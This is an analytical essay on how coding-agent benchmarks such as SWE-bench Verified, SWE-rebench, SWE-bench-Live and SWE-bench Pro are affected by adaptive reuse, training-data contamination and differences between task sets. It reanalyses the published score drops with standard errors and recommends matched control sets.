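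The Ladder guarantees only that, with high probability, the displayed value is close to the true score of the best submission so far. The possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. This guarantee too requires tasks to be drawn independently and stay hidden. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tasks needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so it also matters that participants do not open extra ones.

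Neither guarantee is much use at the size of an agent benchmark. Suppose the maintainers want to score 20 models to within 10 points with 95% confidence. If the developers fix all 20 in advance, a standard bound requires 334 tasks. If they choose the models adaptively, putting these numbers into the published theorems gives roughly 30,000 tasks for the Ladder and over a million for Thresholdout, even with a budget of one. These are worst-case figures with loose constants, so the mechanisms may work well on much smaller sets, but the theorems don't guarantee that for a set of 120 tasks.

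Simpler limits may be more practical. In 2015, Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, mainly restricted how often participants could submit and to some extent rounded their scores. ARC Prize also limits testing on its semi-private puzzles. A cap helps because testing fewer variants reduces the overstatement in the best score. In the best-of-many calculation, cutting the number of independent variants from 20 to three lowers the expected overstatement on 120 tasks from 8.5 points to 3.9. Rounding has to be very coarse to help, because Blum and Hardt's attack works as long as the rounding error is no more than 1/√n, or about 9 points on 120 tasks.

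In practice, adaptive reuse seems to have done less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions and found little sign of inflated scores. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred such competitions with a similar conclusion. One explanation is that developers mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, which has the same effect as the Ladder.

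Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protection extends to benchmarks that report several criteria, because many more submissions can then be best on at least one. They tested attacks on four language-model benchmarks. When the feedback covered separate tasks, the attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the feedback covered only the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. But the attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. The estimate above for testing Claude Opus 4.6 on one SWE-rebench batch was about $320, and at that price 2,048 submissions would cost some $650,000. For agent benchmarks, selection among a few dozen variants is the more realistic worry.

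### Comparing scores from different batches

Replacing the tasks regularly limits reuse, but the new batch may be easier or harder than the old one. Suppose model X scores 50% on January's tasks and a newer model, Y, scores 56% on February's. If a third model, C, was unchanged but went from 40% to 46%, then X and Y each beat C by 10 points, and there is no evidence that Y is better than X.

Educational testers call this linking. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the two usual methods: giving different groups some of the same questions, or giving the same people both tests. For a rolling benchmark, this means keeping some tasks from batch to batch or re-testing older models, as SWE-rebench's maintainers do for a while. Linking does not remove sampling error. If each comparison with C has a standard error of 4.2 points, as in the earlier example, comparing X and Y through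 C has a standard error of 5.9 points.

Contamination can spoil a link between two batches of tasks, whether the link relies on common tasks or common models. Newer models may have trained on common tasks that were published, so those tasks would have to stay private. If a common model trained on the older batch but not the newer one, its score drops even if the two are equally hard, and the maintainers would wrongly conclude that the new tasks are harder. The safest common models are those released before either batch appeared, run with the same harness both times.

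A harder batch also won't necessarily lower every score by the same amount. If it cuts each model's odds of success by a third, a model at 50% falls to 40%, but a model at 90% falls only to about 86%. Statistical models can allow for this. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), for example, fits a separate curve for each benchmark to relate its scores to a shared scale of ability.

Fitting such curves reliably requires many systems that have been tested on both versions of a benchmark. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of an estimate, made by the research organisation METR, of how long a task an AI system can complete. Seven systems had results on both. When one system's figure was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so a constant shift on the logarithmic scale would not convert old results to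 new ones accurately. Based on this case and a pair of knowledge tests, Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take 23 to 31 systems with results on both versions. The 34 systems with February 2026 scores on SWE-rebench might be enough if most of them had also been tested on the January tasks.

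## Scores on old public tasks compared with newly created ones

A model that has benefited from leaked answers should do worse on tasks created after its training ended. In 2025, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live each compared agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified with their scores on newer tasks. Both reported lower scores on the newer tasks, in one case less than half as high. But an old set and a new set can differ in much more than age. Comparisons of older and newer tasks within one set, including the most recent ones from 2026, mostly show little or no drop.

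### A break at the training cutoff

Contamination should leave a recognisable pattern over time. Suppose researchers score two models on tasks from nine consecutive months, and the models' training data ends at different times:

| Tasks created | Model A (data ends in June) | Model B (data ends in September) |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 50% | 54% |
| July to September | 38% | 54% |
| October to December | 38% | 42% |

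Each model's score drops 12 points on tasks created after its training cutoff. If the cause were harder tasks in July, both models' scores would have dropped that month. The pattern across both models is therefore much stronger evidence of contamination than one model's decline, although errors in the task dates or stated cutoffs would make it less clear.

LiveCodeBench (2024), a rolling collection of programming-contest problems, is the template for this kind of test. According to Jarmak, LiveCodeBench labelled each problem with its release date and found that some model families did substantially worse on problems published after their training cutoffs. Contest problems suit this method because they are self-contained and have clear publication dates. Repository issues suit it less well, since people may discuss a bug in a public chat long before anyone reports it.

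More recent models showed no such break in *InteractBench* (2026), a set of contest problems in which some information is hidden at the start. The test covered six model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For each year, it averaged a model's first-attempt scores on all problems from that year onwards, and these averages changed gradually.

This method could easily hide a break. If a model solves 50% of the problems in each of four years and 30% in the fifth, with equal numbers of problems each year, its averages from each year onwards are 46%, 45%, 43%, 40% and 30%. The sudden 20-point drop then looks like a steepening decline. Grouping problems by whole years is also too coarse when the cutoff falls in the middle of a year.

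*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports a similar check on agents that repair LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers. With both harnesses tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on issues fixed after the models' release than on earlier ones. This seems to be only weak evidence against contamination. Experts reviewed the patches from one harness, mini-SWE-agent, that had passed the tests, and judged all of them invalid. The post-release issues also included fewer medium and hard cases, which may explain the higher scores.

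### Dividing SWE-bench Verified by likely exposure

Researchers can also look for contamination without collecting new tasks. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates which of a benchmark's fixes were probably in a model's training data. It checks whether the model can complete distinctive snippets from a repository, and whether the fix was still in that repository's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, it counts the task as contaminated. The remaining tasks serve as the unseen ones, even though they are just as old.

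Wu and colleagues applied this to published results on SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. When they removed the contaminated tasks, the top ten submissions' resolved rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% of their original value, so a rate of 50% would fall below 40%. In Verified, "medium" meant tasks expected to take one to four hours.

Something other than exposure may explain some of this fall. Wu and colleagues check whether each block of code that a fix changed has a match in the later code. When the matching is inconclusive, they run the task's tests on the later version. Large fixes are more likely to count as unseen, because they have more blocks that someone might since have rewritten, and they are also harder to reproduce. Comparing tasks within one difficulty level reduces this problem, but the "one to four hours" level is broad.

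They also report that the loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and conclude that newer models generalise better. That may be right, but the percentages are misleading because they are relative to scores that have risen. A model that falls from 10% to 6% has lost 40% of its score, and one that falls from 80% to 76% has lost 5%, although both fell by four points. The 5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the loss of over 20% for the top ten submissions, unless the two figures cover different tasks or systems.

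### SWE-rebench: seven models on old and new tasks

The direct comparisons between Verified and fresh repository tasks use older models. Badertdinov and colleagues used one simple harness to run seven open models from 2024 and early 2025, five times each, on Verified and on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. They chose these models because of the higher risk that the models had been trained on Verified.

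| Model | Verified | March–April 2025 | Drop in points | Share of score lost | New score if every model lost 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 46% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 38% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 38% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 24% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 18% | 7.0% |
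| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 40% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 | 35% | 3.0% |

The full test had 294 tasks, with 105 in the March–April part. The second number is inferred from the percentages of tasks that each model solved at least once in five runs, which all correspond to whole numbers out of 105. With 105 new tasks and 500 old ones, the standard error of the March DeepSeek model's drop is at most 4.6 points, so chance can't explain its 18.4-point drop. Qwen2.5-72B's drop of 2.0 points has a standard error of up to 3.2 points and could easily be chance.

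DeepSeek's models lost the most points, but this doesn't show that they were the most contaminated, because a model with a higher score loses more points when the tasks get harder. The last column of the table shows the score each model would have if every model had lost 38% of its score. All seven actual scores are within about three points of these figures, which is roughly one standard error for the DeepSeek models. The drops are therefore consistent with a new set that is harder for every model, but also with every model having gained from contamination in proportion to its score.

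Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 is a better test, because a difference in difficulty should affect both about equally. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified but trailed it by 0.6 on the new tasks, a change of 5.1 points. One explanation is that DeepSeek's later training used Verified's answers, or many tasks in the same format, which would make the improvement partly specific to the benchmark.

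The 5.1 points are not clearly beyond chance, however. Run-to-run variation alone gives a standard error of 1.9 points, and the choice of tasks adds more. If the two versions' success rates on a single task typically differ by 25 percentage points, the standard error is

25 × √(1/500 + 1/105) = 2.7 points

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.2 to 10.4 points, which just includes zero. If the typical difference is 35 points, the standard error rises to 3.8 points.

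Including the January 2025 tasks in SWE-rebench weakens the case a little. The March version led by 2.6 points on those tasks, which number 117 by the same reasoning. When they are added to the later tasks, its lead is 1.1 points on 222 fresh tasks, so its advantage shrinks by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.0. But January's tasks were public before the March version came out, so they may not have been fresh for that version. The comparison gives some reason to suspect contamination or targeting, but it is far from proof.

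### SWE-bench-Live: a drop of 24 points

Zhang and colleagues found a bigger drop. When they wrote, the best systems on Verified's public leaderboard scored above 60%, while the best result on SWE-bench-Live was 19.25%. They noted that leaderboard entries often use many attempts or repeated rounds of work on each task. For a fair comparison, they ran their own best combination, the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Verified with the settings they had used for the new tasks, and it scored 43.20%.

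Using the same settings therefore reduced the apparent drop from over 40 points to 24. The remaining drop has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it's far too large to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether agents did better in repositories already used in SWE-bench. The combination resolved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from those repositories and 18.89% of the 1,103 from others. (These rates average 19.56%, slightly above the reported total of 19.25%, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong.) The researchers took the difference as a sign that agents had overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories, especially because agents generally do worse in larger projects. The SWE-bench repositories average 223,000 lines of code, compared with 68,000 for the others.

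The difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1 and a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 10. It isn't statistically significant, even before accounting for the tendency of tasks from the same project to succeed or fail together.

Even if the difference is real, familiarity with the repositories explains little of the total drop. If the combination had scored 22.96% on all the new tasks, its score would still have fallen 20.2 points from Verified, about 85% of the actual 24.0-point drop.

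The 216 tasks also come from a different mix of projects than the tasks in Verified, so the scores behind the remaining 20-point difference are still not directly comparable. Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray supply 210 of the 216, and none come from Django, which supplies nearly half the tasks in Verified.

### Older and newer tasks from the same pipeline

SWE-bench-Live's own tasks span more than a year, so Zhang and colleagues could compare older and newer tasks while keeping the pipeline, harness and model the same. They plotted the resolved rate of OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each quarter from early 2024 to early 2025. The rate dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024, then recovered, and showed no clear trend.

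The model's version name is dated 19 February 2025, so its training data could have included many of the 2024 issues and their fixes, but none from after that date. If ordinary exposure to code on GitHub had helped a great deal, the model should have done worse on the 2025 tasks, but its success rate rose. However, with roughly 260 tasks in each quarter, the difference between two quarters has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a drop of five points could go unnoticed.

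This result doesn't rule out that prior exposure to Verified's tasks has raised models' scores on it. Most GitHub issues appear online in a few places, while people have copied Verified's tasks and answers widely, written about them and used them to choose between versions of a system. A model might learn little from an ordinary fix but a lot from a famous benchmark. Comparing tasks by date within SWE-bench-Live would detect only the effect of exposure to ordinary fixes.

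Results were similar on SWE-rebench's January and March–April tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on both groups and reported a noticeable decline only for GPT-4.1, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The standard error of that 4.4-point drop is between five and six points, so one drop of this size among 13 configurations isn't surprising.

Four of the models came out in 2024, before any of these tasks existed, so they serve as a control. On average, they scored 1.9 points higher on the later tasks, while the nine configurations released after 1 March 2025 scored about the same on both groups. If the newer models had trained on the January tasks, they would lose ground to the older ones on the later tasks, as they did here. But the difference is only about two points, well within chance for groups of 117 and 105 tasks.

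Adamenko and colleagues used the Aider harness to compare ten models on the 200 SWE-MERA tasks from late 2024 and the 528 from 2025. Within the six attempts allowed per task, DeepSeek-R1 solved 50.0% of the older tasks and 40.2% of the newer ones, a difference of 9.8 points with a standard error of 4.1. The researchers thought that only DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs did better on the older tasks.

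The full results suggest that the newer tasks were slightly harder in general. Eight of the ten models scored lower on them, and the average score fell from 24.8% to 21.0%, a relative drop of 15%. One of the eight was Codestral, which came out in May 2024 and so can't have trained on fixes merged after that. Both groups of tasks were therefore new to it, yet its score fell from 10.5% to 8.7%. This relative drop of 17% is close to DeepSeek-R1's 20%, though Codestral solved so few tasks that its figure is very uncertain.

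When Adamenko and colleagues kept only the tasks that a language model had rated very high quality, DeepSeek-R1 was the only model with a significant difference. The version they tested dates from May 2025, so it may have seen some of the 2024 tasks. But one significant result among the ten models tested is not strong evidence.

None of these three comparisons shows a clear break at a training cutoff. They do show that newer tasks are not necessarily much harder for agents, so the large score drops from Verified need another explanation.

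### How the old and new sets differ

Human screening is an obvious possible explanation for the difference in scores, because SWE-bench Verified went through it and the newer sets did not. Jiang and colleagues point out that such screening removes harder and more ambiguous tasks as well as faulty ones. They advise against strictly comparing resolved rates across benchmark families, but think the ranking of models is still informative. Badertdinov and colleagues concede that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue text alone, which would lower scores on that benchmark.

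The effect could be large. Badertdinov and colleagues trained their automatic ratings on the human judgements from OpenAI's screening, and kept 413 of those judgements back as a check. Reviewers had given the tests a poor mark in 180 of the 413 (44%) and the issue description a poor mark in 84 (20%). If SWE-rebench's tasks have similar faults, and if most of the faulty tests reject correct solutions, these faults alone could account for the 38% loss in the table of seven models. Both conditions are uncertain. Tests can also be poor in other ways, such as being too lenient, which would raise scores.

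The automatic ratings cannot yet replace this screening. On issue clarity, the trained model agreed with the human judgement 79% of the time, slightly less than the 80% a program would have achieved by calling every issue clear.

Scores also vary with the size of the fix. On SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in a single file. It resolved fewer than 10% of tasks whose patch touched at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none whose patch touched seven or more files. The average gold patch changes 103 lines in SWE-bench-Live and about 33 in the original SWE-bench. A few very large patches raise the SWE-bench-Live average, and its median is 24 lines.

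A different mixture of small and large fixes could produce a drop as big as the one Zhang and colleagues found. For example, an agent that resolves 48% of small fixes and 8% of large ones, whatever their age, would score 40% on an old set with 80% small fixes and 20% on a new set with 30% small fixes. The real proportions may be less extreme, but a fair comparison would have to report scores for small and large fixes separately. That would also show whether small, simple fixes, which are presumably the easiest to memorise, lose the most.

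Harnesses can distort a comparison even when every model uses the same one. On 300 SWE-bench-Live tasks, GPT-4.1 resolved 11.33% with OpenHands and 16.33% with SWE-agent. The best harness also depended on the model. GPT-4o got its best score with a third harness, Agentless, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its worst. If a new benchmark uses a different harness from the old one, a five-point gap may come from the harness rather than the tasks.

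Using one harness for both sets removes this problem. But Badertdinov and colleagues say developers often tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench. If the shared harness was tuned this way, a drop on new tasks may come from that tuning rather than from the model's training data.

New tasks may also involve recent versions of software libraries that a model has barely seen. Jarmak warns that newly collected tasks can contain a different mixture of repositories, framework generations and issue types. Struggling with a new library is a real weakness that matters to someone choosing a coding tool, but it doesn't show that the model's old scores depended on memorised answers.

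### Matched comparison sets and the inflation gap

A better approach is to choose new tasks that resemble the old ones in everything except exposure. Jarmak calls such a collection a matched control set and defines a model's inflation gap as

inflation gap = score on the public set − score on the matched control set

For repository tasks, she recommends matching old and new tasks on the repository's programming language, size and dependencies, the format of the issue, the expected size of the fix, and how much an agent must search to find the code to change. The model, harness, instructions, tools, number of attempts and grading must also stay the same. Where possible, each public task should have its own new counterpart. For the Django username bug, this could be a recent Django issue whose author suggests a change of a line or two in one file.

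Two sets can have the same average patch size but very different mixtures of small and large patches, so similar averages are not enough. Jarmak recommends checking that the whole distributions overlap, that individual pairs make sense to an engineer, and that the result holds when the worst matches are removed. She also recommends reporting the gap separately for each model, since some models may have had far more exposure than others.

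Evaluators can build a control set in several ways. They can repeat the public benchmark's collection procedure and keep the new tasks private. This gives the best control over exposure, but it's expensive, and the set loses its value if developers use it repeatedly. Collecting recent tasks is cheaper, but they may be harder to match to the old ones. Evaluators can also write new tasks that imitate the old ones, which works for models whose training ended before the imitations came out.

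Outside coding agents, control sets have shown that the gap between scores on public and new questions varies widely between models. Jarmak reports that Haimes and colleagues (2024) made a new version of a public question-answering benchmark and required it to pass four statistical checks of similarity. Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. In a comparable test of school arithmetic, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) found drops of up to eight points on new questions. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and many leading models hardly dropped. Applying an average correction to every model would therefore be wrong for most of them.

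The closest attempt for repository tasks is the study by Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan. According to Jarmak, models did about three times as well on Verified as on the control tasks, and about six times as well at finding which files to edit. But the control tasks matched Verified only in coming from popular open-source Python projects. Nobody had established that the individual issues were equally hard, so she treats the result as an indication of the effect's direction, not its size.

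Even a perfect match between the control tasks and the public ones would not show what caused the inflation gap, which combines the effects of memorised answers, familiarity with the repositories and tuning towards the public benchmark. If all the control tasks come from the same repositories as the public ones, familiarity with the code should help about equally on both sets, so the gap mainly reflects memorisation and tuning. Evaluators would need another way to separate these two effects.

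A matched set doesn't have to be large to test the biggest claims. With 100 tasks on each side and scores near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points even if pairing doesn't help, which is small enough to tell whether most of a 24-point drop disappears when the tasks are equally hard. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the usual 5% significance level would take almost 1,600 tasks on each side, more than three times the size of Verified. Good pairing would reduce this number.

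## Scores on public repositories compared with private company code

New tasks from public repositories still involve code that models may have trained on. Unpublished company code avoids this. SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025, has tasks from both kinds of code, and the models that Scale tested on both scored lower on the company code. But the companies' projects differ from the public ones in other ways, and Scale hasn't published the results that would help separate the effects of those differences from the effect of having trained on the public code.

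### Three sets with different access

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | anyone | published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale | not on the public leaderboards |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-up codebases | Scale | published |

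Deng and colleagues built the commercial set by contacting early-stage start-ups and buying their engineering repositories. They also describe these purchases as formal partnership agreements, and say they can't release the code for legal reasons. They mention a limit of 50 to 100 tasks per repository, but that can't describe the commercial set, which averages 15.

Scale uses the held-out set to check whether developers have overfitted to the public tasks. This set is less secret, because its code is open source and Scale hides only which tasks it chose.

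### How Scale writes and checks a task

SWE-bench tasks begin with an issue that a pull request resolved. Scale instead looks for two consecutive commits where the later one fixes a bug or adds a feature. This method also works for projects without good issue reports. The agent starts from the earlier commit, and the later one supplies the gold patch and the tests. Scale leaves out trivial edits of up to about ten lines. Its average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines.

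Commit messages rarely explain enough to work from, so people write a description for each task, with a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue and a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If the tests call new functions or classes, the description also gives their names and signatures.

In one public task, the agent must add Google Books as a fallback source of book data for Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. Under the task's requirements, the agent must name one new function `stage_from_google_books`, and must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. Without these requirements, a competent engineer could have chosen another name or handled several matches differently, and might then have failed the hidden tests.

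Without these additions, when agents had only the problem statement, GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent doesn't know what the tests require.

Engineers build each task's environment by hand. Scale then runs the tests on the gold patch several times and drops any task with inconsistent results. Reviewers remove tests that are too broad or irrelevant to the task description, and drop the task if no tests remain. Even so, OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken.

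### The copyleft argument

Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let companies reuse code with few conditions. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. All of Scale's public and held-out tasks come from copyleft projects. Deng and colleagues argue that the licences create a legal barrier that makes the code unlikely to appear in commercial models' training data. The summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, goes further, stating that copyleft licences "legally restrict" such use.

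How much protection the GPL gives depends on what AI companies do. The licence sets conditions for distributing software and does not mention training a model, so a company may conclude that the conditions don't apply to training, or that the risk is worth taking. In a Hacker News discussion of the benchmark, one commenter asked what in the licence would put a company off. Another, who claimed to have worked on this at Google, wrote that the company avoids restrictively licensed code "to the best of our abilities". This supports Scale's argument, but only for one company and on an anonymous person's word. The qualifier may also reflect how hard it is to filter out GPL code, because people copy it into other projects, sometimes without the licence notice.

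Jain (2026) rejects the argument that copyleft licences help keep public code out of training data. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, he lists SWE-bench Pro with Verified and Multilingual as benchmarks whose public repositories end up in training data and inflate scores. But the evidence he cites is OpenAI's audit of Verified, and most of the projects in Verified have permissive licences. He also works for a company with a competing benchmark.

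Even a strict filter on repository licences may miss bug reports, discussions and blog posts that quote a fix. The public tasks have also been on Hugging Face since September 2025, so developers who want to avoid them have to exclude them deliberately. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition, which makes coding agents, says it checked that its training tasks shared no repositories with SWE-bench Pro. This check covers the tasks its model practised on, but not necessarily the web text the underlying model first learned from.

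The licences therefore probably reduce exposure for some models, by an unknown amount. This could make the public set worse for ranking models, because if one company filters GPL code from its training data and another doesn't, the second company's model has an advantage. With permissively licensed code, both models would probably have had similar exposure.

### Public and commercial scores in 2025

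The paper has two lists of public scores, and the size of the drop from public to commercial code depends on which list is used. According to Scale AI's project notes, runs for the original paper were limited to $2 and 50 steps per task, while later runs had a limit of 250 steps and no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the public tasks under the original limits and 42.7% under the later ones. Its commercial score is 9.1%, so the drop is either 8.5 or 33.6 points.

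Deng and colleagues do not state the budget for the commercial scores. But the public leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, compares them with the small-budget public scores, so those are probably the right match:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | 2.7 |
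| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

If the tasks are independent draws, as the standard errors here assume, chance is unlikely to explain the drops in GPT-5's and Sonnet 4's scores, but it could explain the other three drops. Opus 4.1 moved from third place to first, and Gemini overtook Sonnet 4. The change at the top means little, because Opus 4.1 resolved only about six more commercial tasks than GPT-5.

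None of these models can have gained much from the benchmark's publication, because Scale tested the versions available on 18 September 2025, around the time it released the tasks. If exposure contributed to these drops, it was exposure to the open-source projects and their fixes.

### The leaderboards in autumn 2026

For newer models, Scale has switched to the mini-swe-agent harness. Scale Labs' page gives the public scores, and the AI company Morph copied the commercial leaderboard on 14 September 2026. Four models have mini-swe-agent results on both:

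| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 3.5 |

GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set but trailed it by 3.7 points on the commercial set, a swing of 10.9 points. Even if the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the swing would be only 5.0 points, so the swing would be just significant if this were the only pair compared. But it is the largest of the six pairwise swings among these four models, which makes it less surprising.

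Larger drops can come from comparing runs with different settings. Morph pairs GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% with a public score of 41.8%, a difference of 27 points. The commercial score matches the paper's medium-effort result, while the public score comes from a high-effort run with the larger budget. Claude Opus 4.5 (45.9% public, 23.4% commercial) and Gemini 3 Pro (43.3% public, 18.0% commercial) also drop by more than 20 points. Those drops may be real, or they may partly reflect a similar difference in budget.

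Scores can also shift between runs with the same stated limits. On Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, GPT-5 at high effort with the larger budget initially scored 36.3%, 5.5 points lower than the current figure.

The commercial scores show that most of the recent progress isn't confined to public code. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the best score in these two tables rose by about 36 points on the public set and 34 on the commercial set. The new harness and larger budgets probably helped on both. If models had improved mainly by learning the public tasks or repositories, their commercial scores should have risen much less.

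The disadvantage on company code doesn't seem to have grown between the 2025 and 2026 tables. In the 2025 table, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 26% to 53% lower on the commercial set than on the public one. In the 2026 table, they are 17% to 47% lower. Odds are a better comparison than percentage points here because the newer scores are much higher. Some of the newer models may have trained on the published tasks, but these results are weak evidence against a large effect from that training, since the models and the harness also changed.

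The highest scores on public repositories have no matching scores on private company code. OpenAI says the best public-set result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Morph cites a list of developers' own results in which Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 89.9%, but Scale's commercial leaderboard had no entry for that model. Developers also tend to report higher scores because they use their own harnesses. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% with its developer's harness and 41.0% with Scale's, a difference as large as GPT-5.4's drop from public to company code.

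### Other differences between the sets

Scale has given two explanations for the lower commercial scores. Deng and colleagues take them as a sign of the difficulty of working in company codebases, while Scale Labs' page describes them as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise to code they haven't seen. Both may be right, but only the second involves models' prior exposure to the code.

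The choice of repositories alone could produce a drop of this size. On the public set, all the models scored below 10% on some repositories, while some models scored above 50% on others. Suppose repositories' resolved rates typically differ from their average by 15 points. The difference between an average over 11 repositories and one over 18 then has a standard error of

15 × √(1/11 + 1/18) = 5.7 points

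Combining this with the 3.5 points from the choice of tasks gives about 6.7 points, so a ten-point drop would be within the usual range of chance. This holds even though all the models dropped, because every model would score lower if Scale happened to buy code from start-ups with unusually hard projects.

The two sets may also contain different types of code. Deng and colleagues did all their detailed analysis on the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial one. They found that models generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript, and much worse when a fix involved many files. They don't report how common these languages and large fixes are in the commercial set. A start-up whose engineers all know the product may also leave agents less documentation than an open-source project that depends on outside contributors.

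Differences in the task descriptions could matter even more. Leaving out the requirements and interface lowered GPT-5's score on public tasks by 17.5 points, more than any drop in the two tables. If the description writers had less material for the start-ups' code, or made more mistakes, commercial scores would fall for reasons unrelated to training data. Outsiders can't check this because they can't read the commercial tasks. Agents may also raise their public scores by copying fixes from the repositories' history, which would explain part of the drop if the commercial containers have no such history.

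Morph reports that Scale released a second, corrected version of the public set on 22 September 2026, with 642 validated tasks in place of the original 731. The scores in the tables come from the original version. If Scale hasn't checked the commercial tasks as thoroughly, future comparisons will also partly reflect differences in how many faulty tests each set contains.

Scale could remove much of this uncertainty without publishing any private code. It could report the languages and patch sizes in the commercial set, then compare scores on public and commercial tasks that match on both, as Jarmak recommends for old and new tasks. Even if exposure causes none of the drop, the commercial score is useful to a company choosing a coding agent, at least if the company's code resembles a young start-up's. It may be a poor guide to how well an agent would handle a bank's thirty-year-old payment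 system.

### The missing held-out scores

The held-out set could be used to test the narrower question of whether developers have trained on or tuned to the published tasks. It suits this purpose better than the commercial set because Scale built it to mirror the public set, with the same kinds of licence and the same method.

Scale does not appear to have published any results on the held-out set. Deng and colleagues report none, and Scale Labs says on its page that it will keep them off the public leaderboards because it is reserving the set for future analysis and internal evaluations. A leaderboard would let developers adapt their agents to the set through repeated scoring, but a single comparison of public and held-out scores would reveal very little about it.

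A comparison of public and held-out scores should include a model from before September 2025, which can't have trained on the published tasks. Suppose this older model scores 42% on the public set and 40% on the held-out set, while a model from late 2026 scores 62% and 54%. The older model's two-point gap estimates the difference in difficulty between the sets. The newer model's gap is six points wider, which would suggest that it has benefited from the tasks' publication. If the two models' results differ on about 30% of the tasks, the standard error of those six points is about 2.8 points, so the comparison could detect an effect of this size.

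Morph describes a case from September 2026 in which someone who had submitted a result of 570 out of 731 public tasks (78%) asked Scale not to publish it. The submitter explained that the run had been adaptive and that seven of the patches were made after earlier attempts at the same tasks had failed. Reworking answers this way would not raise a score on tasks the submitter had never seen.

### CursorBench

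Some companies build private benchmarks from their own work. Cursor selects tasks for CursorBench with Cursor Blame, a feature that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. According to Jain, this gives the team a request and a reference solution for each task. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's internal codebase and other controlled sources. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) relays a slightly different account from the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush, in which engineers record the questions they ask a model and the pull requests they submit as answers.

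The tasks are broader than those in SWE-bench Pro. According to Epoch AI, they include understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning, and reviewing code, as well as editing it. The instructions are also much shorter. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task with only a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model questions the diagnosis. Because such requests allow many good answers, Cursor uses AI agents as graders.

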